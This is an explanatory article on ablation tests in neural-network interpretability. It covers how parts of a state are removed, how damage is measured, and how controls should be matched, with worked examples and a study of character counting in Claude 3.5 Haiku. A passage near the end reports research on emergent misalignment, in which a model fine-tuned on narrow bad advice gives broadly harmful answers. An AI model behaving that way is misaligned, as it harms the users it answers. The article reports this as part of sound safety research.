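# Ablation tests of interpretability decompositions: what they show about causal necessity, and how they mislead

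## What does an ablation test claim to show?

In an ablation test, a researcher deletes or overwrites part of a neural network's internal state while the network processes an input, lets the computation finish, and measures how much worse the output becomes. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use the test to check proposals about which parts of the state matter. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain direction inside a language model represents "this text is in French". If the model gets worse at predicting French text after that direction is removed, the drop counts as evidence, but it is harder than it seems to determine how strong the evidence is and exactly which claim it supports.

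Ablation tests descend from lesion studies in neuroscience, a parallel that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws explicitly. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts one such case, in which surgery on the hippocampus left the patient H.M. with a severe inability to form new memories, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming them. But a lesion also disrupts intact regions connected to the damaged one, so the site of the damage is not necessarily the site of the lost function. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* gives this caution about lesions, and it applies to neural networks too.

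### The state and its parts

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An attention sublayer moves information between positions, and a feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ performs

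$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The next-token loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. A removal that adds 0.1 nats to the loss cuts the geometric mean of the right token's probability by roughly a tenth.

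*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer writes to it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The paper also points out that the stream's coordinates have no special standing, because the model behaves the same if you rotate the vector together with every matrix that reads or writes it. Researchers therefore can't read the meaningful parts of the state off its individual numbers and need a decomposition, which is any rule that proposes what those parts are.

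The simplest decomposition uses a subspace, meaning all the vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. Each state then splits into a component inside the subspace and a perpendicular remainder. To find a candidate direction, researchers often train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. A successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from the state at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a state that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. The state may do so only because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both the state and the refusal.

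Directions also interfere with each other. If every property had a direction at right angles to all the others, a state with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can store more properties than they have dimensions, with some interference, and called this superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three properties whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one property is active, a reading along its own direction gives its full value, and readings along the other two give minus half of it. A decoder that discards negative numbers therefore recovers the state exactly. When all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the state is the same as when none is active.

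Because of this overlap, ablating one direction also removes part of any direction that overlaps with it. If only the first property is active in the same plane, deleting everything along the second direction lowers the reading of the first by a quarter, even though the second property was absent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate, learned model that rewrites a state $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, $x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b$, or with nothing left out,

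$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $d_i$ is a decoder direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input (zero for most $i$), $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the sum misses. A feature is a direction together with the rule for when and how strongly it is active, and the dictionary is the full set of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries for the small language model Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the state had dimensions. The training penalised both the squared reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. The errors still held 1 to 15 percent of the variance, and deleting the residual-stream errors badly hurt the model's performance.

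### Necessity, sufficiency and contribution

An ablation test bears most directly on a but-for claim, that the model would have done better or worse without a given part. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume and the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the interpretability version, in which a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear.

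With a loss in place of a yes-or-no behaviour, necessity becomes a matter of degree. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on input $x$, and $L_{-S}(x)$ for the loss on the same input when a researcher removes part $S$ at a chosen place and leaves everything upstream as it was. Then $S$ is necessary on a distribution of inputs $D$ to the extent that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L_{-S}(x) - L(x)\right] > 0.$$

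The claim is relative to every term in that expression. A part can be necessary on French text but not on English, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that results of this kind do not extend beyond the prompts used to obtain them. Averaging over inputs can also hide a large effect. If removing a part raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred and has no effect elsewhere, the mean rises by only 0.02 nats. The place matters because information can be necessary at a position in an early layer but not in a later one, after attention has copied it elsewhere. The measure matters too. In a test by Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the small model GPT-2 got no arithmetic item right, so no removal could have lowered its accuracy, whatever the effect on the probabilities.

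There is some disagreement about whether ablation can show necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and hold that average effects over a set of prompts don't establish it. That seems too strict for a network that always computes the same output from the same input, because one can run a single prompt with and without the part. Mueller counts this easy access to counterfactuals as an advantage of networks over, say, clinical trials. Joshi and colleagues make a related demand that is harder to dismiss, that the researcher say what stays fixed. An ablated vector must still take some value, and researchers can remove a part in three different ways, by setting its vector to zero, to an average or to its value from another prompt.

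Necessity is easy to confuse with sufficiency and with contribution. A petrol car needs petrol to run, but petrol isn't sufficient if the battery is flat. Either of two house keys is sufficient to open the door, so neither is necessary while the other is available. A singer in a choir of forty contributes to the sound, but she isn't necessary, because the choir can still sing every note without her.

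To test sufficiency instead, researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, insert the part's value from a clean run, and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either word, the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the completion back, but restoring the head's output alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

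A successful restoration can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which an inserted value changes the answer through a route that is normally dormant. The edit is sufficient to change the output, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that the unedited model uses.

Contribution is a weaker relation than either. A part contributes if it helps produce the output when the model runs normally, whether or not the output would be worse without it. Many contributions show up as small necessities on a fine-grained measure but not on a coarse one, much as a choir of forty becomes only slightly quieter when it loses one voice.

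### Three claims behind one drop

Now suppose that a removal does a lot of damage. It is tempting to draw several conclusions from the one number. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could bear a stronger reading than the evidence supported, which they put down to the field's unsettled vocabulary more than to unreliable findings. For ablation tests, three claims need separating:

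- The dependence claim: the model needed what the researcher removed.
- The content claim: it needed the information in the removed part, and the size or strangeness of the change does not explain the damage.
- The decomposition claim: the method that proposed the part cuts the state into the right pieces.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) identified nine SAE features that seemed to support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Removing all nine at the last position of the prompt reduced accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent. This shows that the model's performance on that task depends on the nine features as a group, when they are removed at that position and by that method.

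The first test does not settle the content claim, because an edited state may be unlike anything the network met in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a risk of ablation in general. So the researchers also ran 20 trials of a matched control, removing nine other features with a similar firing rate and strength, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. The failure in the first test was therefore not simply the result of removing nine features with that level of activity.

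Ablating a component can do clearly more damage than ablating controls without settling what the component does. Huang found five attention heads in GPT-2 whose removal, one at a time, reduced performance on a word-copying task by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads. Removing the same heads also hurt the model on unrelated arithmetic, so some of the harm may have been general disruption. The excess damage on copying, 0.139 nats, was not reliably larger than the excess from removing random sets of heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

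A drop in performance provides little evidence for the decomposition claim. If we delete the whole plane spanned by two feature directions, the damage is the same whichever pair of axes we draw in that plane, so it gives no reason to prefer "French" and "formal" over two blends of them. Training an SAE does not settle the choice either, since several sparse decompositions can score about equally well on its objective, as Joshi and colleagues note.

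Finding the right pieces also does not establish what they do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an SAE on artificial data whose learned directions matched the true ones with a precision of 1.00. However, an SAE entry with a matching direction can still be inactive when the true property is present, and intervening on that entry will then not do what its label implies. Shi and colleagues therefore grade the recovery of a direction and its causal use as separate levels of claim, each with its own evidence.

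### Where the errors lie

Most disputes about ablation results are about whether a model's dependence on a component shows what that component represents. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the ablation changes the model's behavior and whether the researcher's claim about the component is true.

| | The removal does damage | The removal does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| **The model needed the content** | Correct positive | False negative: for example, another part carries the same information |
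| **The model did not need the content** | False positive: for example, the edit pushed the state somewhere the network cannot handle | Correct negative |

Although necessity is defined in terms of damage, a false negative is possible because the rows of the table concern content and the columns concern one part that carries it. Mueller borrows an example from the literature on causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and the bottle breaks. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. Neither throw was necessary, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the bottle would have broken without any rock. Similarly, if removing one feature does no harm, the model can do without that feature, but it doesn't follow that the model can do without the information it carries.

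An ablation test gives a false positive when the intervention itself disrupts the model and a researcher takes the damage as evidence that the model needed the removed content. For example, overwriting a state with very large values can damage the model's output regardless of what information the state held. Matched controls guard against this error. They give little protection against false negatives, because when neither the ablation nor the control does harm, the result looks the same whether the model doesn't use the content or has a second copy of it.

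## How is a part of the state removed, and how is the damage measured?

To remove part of the state, the researcher pauses the network at a chosen layer, replaces the state $h$ at one or more token positions with a new vector computed from it, and then runs the later layers. Three formulas for the new vector are common. They can lead to different conclusions about the same feature because they differ in what else they remove.

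### Projection, subtraction and masking

Projection deletes everything the state holds in a chosen subspace. The researcher picks $k$ directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and writes them as the columns of a matrix $Q$. The product $Q^\top h$ is a list of $k$ numbers, the state's coordinates along those directions. Multiplying the list by $Q$ turns it back into a vector, which is the part of $h$ that lies inside the subspace. Subtracting that vector gives

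$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

For a single direction $d$ of length one, the formula reduces to $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$. A linear reading of $h'$ along any direction in the subspace gives exactly zero. The formula removes everything in the subspace, regardless of how it got there, so it deletes the property of interest and anything that overlaps with it. Researchers sometimes set the coordinates in the subspace to an average, or to values from another prompt, instead of zero.

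Feature subtraction is narrower. The researcher runs the SAE's encoder on $h$ to get the strengths $f_i(h)$, picks a set $S$ of features, and subtracts only what those features contribute:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

The full decomposition is $h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$, so subtracting the contributions of the features in $S$ leaves $\sum_{i \notin S} f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$, which is the other features, the constant and the reconstruction error. The subtraction changes nothing on a token where no feature in $S$ is active. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) removes features in this way.

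In the masked version, the researcher sets the strengths in $S$ to zero and puts the SAE's output in place of the state:

$$h' = \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(h)\, d_i + b = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, d_i - \varepsilon(h).$$

The last term is the SAE's reconstruction error, which masking brings into the network along with the removal, even when $S$ is empty. This error can matter a great deal, and in Pythia-70M, deleting the errors alone badly hurt the model. The baseline for a masked run should therefore be the unmasked reconstruction, not the clean model. Suppose the clean model has a loss of 3.00 nats, the unmasked reconstruction 3.25, and the reconstruction without one feature 3.27. Compared with the clean model, removing the feature seems to add 0.27 nats, but the removal accounts for only 0.02 of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses the unmasked baseline when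 it measures how single features change the output, so that the two runs differ only in whether the feature is present.

Even with the right baselines, subtraction and masking can give different results. Both delete the same vector, $\sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, but subtraction deletes it from $h$ and masking deletes it from $h - \varepsilon$. Later layers are nonlinear, so the same deletion can do more damage from one starting point than from the other. Subtraction is the better default for claims about the original network because it keeps the network closer to its normal operation. Masking suits questions about a network that runs on the SAE's output.

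The measured damage also depends on the positions at which features are subtracted. Guo and colleagues subtracted features at every position except the first. They estimated a non-negligible effect for 548 feature-task pairs, and in 213 of those pairs the feature never fired at the final position of the prompt. For those 213 pairs, subtracting the feature only at the final position would have changed nothing, and the test would have found no damage.

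### The same feature removed three ways

Take a state with only two dimensions and two features, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both directions have length one, and they overlap, with $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.8$. Let feature 1 be active with strength 2 and feature 2 with strength 1, so that

$$h = 2\,d_1 + 1\,d_2 = (2.8,\ 0.6).$$

Subtracting feature 1 removes $(2, 0)$ and leaves $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is exactly $d_2$. Projecting out $d_1$ removes the whole first coordinate, including the 0.8 that came from feature 2, and leaves $(0, 0.6)$. A reading along $d_2$ now gives 0.36, whereas feature 2 alone would give 1, so the projection has destroyed about two thirds of a feature the researcher did not mean to touch. The removed energy, which is the squared length of what the edit removes, is 4 for the subtraction and 7.84 for the projection.

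When feature 1 is absent, subtraction changes nothing, but projection still does the same damage to feature 2, as with the three overlapping properties described earlier.

With a perfect SAE, masking and subtraction give the same vector. They differ when the SAE misses part of the state. Suppose it misses $(0, 0.3)$, so that the true state is $(2.8, 0.9)$ and its unmasked reconstruction is $(2.8, 0.6)$.

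| Operation | What it leaves | What it takes out | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $d_1$ | (0, 0.9) | (2.8, 0) | Clean state (2.8, 0.9) |
| Subtract feature 1 | (0.8, 0.9) | (2, 0) | Clean state (2.8, 0.9) |
| Reconstruct without feature 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 0.3) | Unmasked reconstruction (2.8, 0.6) |

Whether subtraction or projection is the better test depends on the claim. After the subtraction, a later layer that reads along $d_1$ still gets 0.8, because feature 2 points partly that way. Projection is therefore the proper test of the claim that the network uses the direction $d_1$. But if the claim concerns feature 1 as the SAE defines it, projection removes too much. Subtraction also depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives a strength of 1.5 when the true value is 2, a quarter of the feature remains after the edit.

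An easy mistake with overlapping directions is to project out each one separately and add up the results. In the example, $h$ has readings of 2.8 along $d_1$ and 2.6 along $d_2$, and subtracting both projections leaves $(-2.08, -0.96)$. A correct removal would leave $(0, 0)$, because the two directions span the whole plane. The researcher has to build perpendicular directions for the plane first and use those as the columns of $Q$.

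Removing one feature can also make the state larger. Suppose two features have directions $(0.28, 0.96)$ and $(0.28, -0.96)$, both with strength 1. Their sum is $(0.56, 0)$, since the second coordinates cancel. Subtracting one of them leaves a vector of length 1, nearly twice as long as the original, and most of it lies in a direction where the original had nothing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses this effect for states that vary along a single direction. Infinitely many SAEs reconstruct such states perfectly, and in some of them two features jointly reconstruct the state. Removing one of the two then leaves an error at right angles to the original direction, and the error grows without limit as the pair turns away from that direction. Harm after such an edit could come from this new component rather than from the loss along the original direction.

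### What each measure can miss

After the edited state passes through the remaining layers, the researcher compares the model's predictions with those from the unedited run. The change in next-token loss is the most general measure, because any text supplies the correct next tokens. However, it depends only on the probability of the right token, and it is insensitive where the model is already confident. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the margin is the right token's score minus the other's. A removal that lowers the margin by 4 raises the loss by only 0.002 nats if the margin starts at 10, but by 2.7 nats if it starts at 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation. They also point out that the right token's log-probability can fall because its own score fell or because a rival's score rose, and these two changes may have different causes inside the network.

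KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With $p$ for the clean model's probabilities and $p'$ for those after the removal, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is the rise in loss one would expect if the next token were drawn at random from the clean model's own predictions. In effect, the clean model's predictions serve as the correct answer. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and removing part of its state makes it switch to Canberra, the loss falls but the KL divergence is large.

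KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a removal improved or worsened the model's predictions, but it also can't cancel out in an average the way changes in loss can. If a removal raises the loss by 0.5 nats on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the mean change is zero, although the model's predictions have changed on every token. Some attention heads consistently lower a model's performance on a task, and deleting them along with useful heads can make the total damage look small. Heimersheim and Nanda mention KL divergence as a partial remedy, although it also picks up irrelevant variation. Like the loss, the logit difference can move in either direction, a drawback that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) discusses.

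A logit is a token's score before conversion into a probability. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A component that only signals that some name comes next raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. This makes the measure specific to the choice between the two names, but if a removal stops the model from predicting any name, both logits may fall together and leave the difference unchanged. General damage that flattens all the logits also shrinks the difference, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer separately as well.

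The main advantage of the logit difference is that it is roughly linear. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the difference by about the same amount whatever the other components contribute. Probability is not linear in this way. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting value. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows how much the choice of measure can affect a conclusion. The experimenters replaced feed-forward outputs at different positions in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the relative effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added random noise instead, it was 1.74 and 0.77. They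 patched in values from other runs rather than deleting values, but the measures are calculated the same way in ablation tests.

The rank of the right token and accuracy on a task change only when a threshold is crossed. A removal that cuts a logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5 leaves the top answer unchanged, so rank and accuracy do not change either. The fractional logit difference decrease, the main measure in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), would be 83 percent. The paper also reports the share of predictions that flip, but argues that the continuous measure better reflects what an intervention has done. When ten components each contribute a little, rank and accuracy can also make the one whose removal happens to push the model over the threshold look like the only one that matters. Accuracy also has a floor and a ceiling. GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic could not fall,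 because the model had no correct answers to begin with. Accuracy is still the right measure of whether the model can do the task at all.

The meaning of accuracy depends on how the model answers. In a forced choice, the researcher compares the probabilities of a few fixed options and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. A model that gives the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of 0.002 and "Rome" 0.001 passes this test, although it would almost never write either. In free generation, the model writes its own text and a person or program grades it. This is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. One changed word becomes part of the input for every later word, so a small effect can grow. A model can also fail because it stopped following the answer format, even though its knowledge is intact, or reach the right answer by a longer route after a poor start. Teacher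 forcing, which Guo and colleagues use, falls between the two. The researcher feeds in the right answer token by token and records the probability the model gives each token. Errors can't accumulate this way, but the test doesn't show whether the model would have begun that answer by itself.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict. Ordinary text seldom has a natural pair of answers to compare, so the change in loss is more practical there, together with the KL divergence to catch effects that cancel out in the loss.

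### Rare features and diluted averages

Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, and this makes averages over text misleading. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2 percent of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 1 nat on each of them. The average loss over all tokens rises by

$$0.002 \times 1 = 0.002 \text{ nats}.$$

Where the feature is active, ablating it reduces the correct token's probability by almost two thirds. Averaged over all tokens, the same damage appears negligible, and a disturbance that raises the loss by 0.003 nats on every token would rank as worse.

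The remedy is to report the damage on active tokens separately, along with how often the feature is active. The damage on active tokens measures how much the model relies on the feature when it fires, and multiplying that damage by the feature's frequency gives a rough estimate of how much the feature matters to the model overall. The report should also include the damage on inactive tokens, because attention carries the effects of an edit to later positions. The sample has to be large enough to contain many active tokens, since 10,000 tokens of text would include only about 20 for this feature. Projection usually edits every token to some degree, so its damage can't be separated as clearly into active and inactive tokens.

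Even the damage on active tokens depends on more than the feature's strength. At some tokens the output is very sensitive to a change along the feature's direction, and at others it hardly responds. Write $z$ for the feature's strength at a position, and $g$ for the amount by which the log-probability of the right answer rises when one adds a unit of the feature's direction there. For a small edit, removing the feature lowers the log-probability by about $zg$, and on average by

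$$\mathbb{E}[zg] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \operatorname{Cov}(z, g).$$

The first term multiplies the average strength by the average sensitivity. The second, the covariance, is positive if the feature tends to fire where the model is sensitive to it, and negative if it tends to fire elsewhere. Guo and colleagues derive this split for SAE ablations, summing the terms over every position the ablation edits.

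For a rare feature, the covariance can be nearly the whole effect, so estimating the damage from average strength and average sensitivity can give the wrong answer. Suppose a feature fires with strength 5 on one token in a hundred, and the sensitivity is 0.2 on exactly those tokens and zero elsewhere. The average damage is 0.01 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.01 nats. The average strength is 0.05 and the average sensitivity is 0.002, so their product is 0.0001, and the covariance accounts for the other 99 percent of the damage. If the sensitivity is instead 0.2 only on the tokens where the feature is silent, the product of the averages rises to 0.0099, but the true damage is zero and the covariance cancels the product exactly.

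The general rule is that the covariance outweighs the first term when

$$|\operatorname{corr}(z, g)| \times \operatorname{CV}(z) \times \operatorname{CV}(g) > 1,$$

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. A feature that fires with constant strength on 0.2 percent of tokens has a CV of about 22. If the sensitivity has a CV of 1, a correlation of less than 0.05 is enough.

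Guo and colleagues estimated both terms for features in GPT-2, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The covariance was the larger term in 52 percent of cases for GPT-2, 34 and 39 percent for the Gemma models, and 17 percent for Llama. It reversed the sign of the first term in 26 percent of cases for GPT-2, 17 and 18 percent for the Gemma models, and 4 percent for Llama. Many of the estimates were noisy, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. On the Gemma models, only 27 of 227 and 58 of 447 covariance terms differed reliably from zero. The formula also holds only for small edits, although it predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of the complete single-feature removals that had any effect.

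The size of a removal can be a poor predictor of its effect, as one prompt from the same work shows. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first on an importance score, computed from activations and answer probabilities in unedited runs, had almost no effect. Removing the feature ranked 23rd was an edit only a quarter as long, but it raised the probability to 0.403.

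### Removing a character count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) combines these choices in a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in text wrapped to a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to track how many characters the line already holds, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. The input doesn't state these numbers, because the model receives tokens rather than letters on a page.

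The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, for maximum widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear probe could recover the character count from the state after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. The probe could succeed even if the model spread the count over several directions, and the researchers found signs that it did. In a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that each responded to a particular range of counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping.

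To find the subspace, they averaged the layer-2 states of all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. Averaging removes most of the differences between tokens that are unrelated to the count. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the 150 averages vary most. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages, but they do not necessarily hold most of what is in an individual state. Within these six directions, the averages traced a twisting curve, which resembled a helix in the first three.

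The researchers projected out the top $k$ of these directions at a single early layer, setting the coordinates along them to zero. They compared the result with that of projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension. They measured the change in loss separately for tokens followed by a line break and for all other tokens. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

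Splitting the loss kept the effect on line breaks from being diluted. In lines of 150 characters, at roughly four characters per token, only about one token in 38 is a line break, so a rise of 1 nat there would add less than 0.03 nats to the overall average. The split also allowed a comparison between line breaks and ordinary words. The same edit hit every token, so if it had simply disrupted the network, one would expect predictions of ordinary words to suffer too. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with a random subspace, which may hold much less of the state's energy, so that removing it does less damage for that reason alone.

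The ablation shows that predicting line breaks depends on something in the subspace. To test whether the position on the curve matters, the researchers edited the count without deleting it. Their prompt had an implied width of 50 characters and ended with the line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum" with its preceding space and full stop, needs ten more, so the right prediction is a line break. They then replaced the average state for the true count with the average state for another count $c$:

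$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_c.$$

They made this change at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent, and tried a range of values for $c$. In one version they swapped the entire average vectors, and in another only their components in the six-dimensional subspace. The six-dimensional edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This supports a claim about content that the deletion could not establish, because the edit replaces the old count with a different one and the model's prediction changes with it.

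The researchers ran the same two tests on a second quantity, the number of characters remaining before the end of the line. The model computes it by comparing the current character count with the width of earlier lines, and two directions capture 92 percent of its variance. As before, removing these directions had a large effect only before line breaks, and editing the number changed the prediction.

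Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found the same basic result in Llama-3.1-8B, where probes read the count best at layer 5 and three directions captured 96.8 percent of the variance among the averages. They measured damage as the number of characters between the model's first predicted line break and the correct position, which averaged 13.5 in the intact model. Removing the three directions sharply increased this error at every line width they tested, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace did not. This measure covers only line breaks, so it can't show whether the model's other predictions also got worse.

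Todd and colleagues also found that a subspace can be necessary without being the source of a model's mistakes. Fine-tuning the model on the task cut its error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. When they copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates on a three-dimensional helix for the count into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9.

Ablation is a poor test for a model that already does the task badly, because the model has little accuracy to lose. For example, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that models in the GPT-2 family predicted at most 19.7 percent of line breaks correctly, compared with 71 to 78 percent for Gemma 2. T-Tech found similar curves in several of the stronger models, but relied on probes and did not test whether the models need the curves.

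Gurnee and colleagues warn that one should not generally assume that a subspace found from a set of features, or by principal component analysis, belongs to those features alone, since many others may share it in superposition. Projecting it out would then damage those other features too, as projecting out $d_1$ damaged feature 2 in the two-dimensional example. They consider their own ablation more justified because the character count is active on nearly every token, so other features have less room to share its directions without interference.

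The argument is plausible and fits the small effect on other tokens, but that effect is an average over many kinds of token. If a rare feature shared the subspace, and removing it raised the loss by 1 nat on 0.2 percent of those tokens, the average would rise by only 0.002 nats. A more sensitive check would be to find the tokens outside line breaks where the removal did the most harm and see whether they have anything in common.

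## What should the damage be compared with?

Removing part of a network's state can hurt performance just by changing the state, regardless of what that part held. To check for this, a researcher performs the same operation on another part of the state, the control, and sees whether removing the tested part does more damage. A control rules out another explanation only if it matches the tested removal in the relevant respect. For example, if both removals are equally large, their size can't explain why one does more damage. In the character-count experiment, the random subspace had the same dimension as the tested one but may have held much less energy, so the size of the removal could still explain the difference in damage.

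### Equal dimension

The simplest control for a projection is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, $k$. It tests whether deleting any $k$ directions would have done the same harm. The test is weak because a random subspace usually holds very little of the state.

A random $k$-dimensional subspace holds, on average, $k/d$ of the energy of a state $h$ with $d$ coordinates. To see why, suppose we draw $d$ directions at random, all of length one and at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared readings of $h$ along these directions add up to its squared length, $\|h\|^2$. All directions are equally likely to be drawn, so each squared reading is $1/d$ of the total on average. The first $k$ directions span a random $k$-dimensional subspace, and their shares add up to $k/d$.

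Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, prove this with matrices. Write the $k$ directions as the columns of $Q$. The average of $QQ^\top$ over random draws can't depend on how one rotates the coordinates, so it must be a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. The diagonal entries of $QQ^\top$ always add up to $k$, so the multiple is $k/d$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,\|Q^\top h\|^2 = h^\top\, \mathbb{E}_Q[QQ^\top]\, h = \frac{k}{d}\,\|h\|^2.$$

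This is true of each individual state, regardless of how the states are distributed. A subspace that a researcher has chosen for a reason can hold far more of a state's energy, because real states tend to have much of their energy in a few directions.

Suppose the state has 1,000 dimensions and the tested subspace has 10. Ablating a random 10-dimensional subspace as a control removes 1 percent of the state's energy on average. A subspace chosen because the states vary a lot along it might hold 40 percent. Ablating it would then remove 40 times as much energy as the control, make an edit about 6.3 times as long, and turn the state by 39 degrees instead of 6. If damage grew in proportion to the energy removed, ablating the tested subspace would do 40 times as much damage even if its content were irrelevant. A random subspace would need about 400 dimensions to remove as much energy.

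Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this gap in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses after two system prompts, one describing a reckless author and the other a careful one. The differences between the resulting states gave a four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting these subspaces out on every forward pass. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When Nadaf projected out random subspaces of the same dimension instead, the share was 27.5 percent.

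The random control matched the dimension, the layers and the operation, but Nadaf notes that no control matched the share of the state's energy that the removed subspace carries. A random 4-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional state holds on average 0.08 percent of the energy. The control therefore shows that projecting out something at three layers doesn't by itself prevent misalignment, but it hardly tests whether removing another subspace with similar energy would. The coherence of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100 after the original projection, which is evidence against general breakage. But the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was trained on, and Nadaf can't rule out that the projection removed its capacity to represent any bad character.

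Nadaf also tested whether the projection worked by disturbing the model's usual assistant persona, because the subspaces overlapped with a direction associated with that persona (mean cosine 0.565). The misalignment rate was still zero after Nadaf made the removed subspaces perpendicular to that direction. A specific control like this can be more informative than a random one, but it tests only one alternative explanation.

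### Equal energy

Matching energy requires an average over the states the experiment actually edits. For a projection onto the columns of $Q$, the removed energy is

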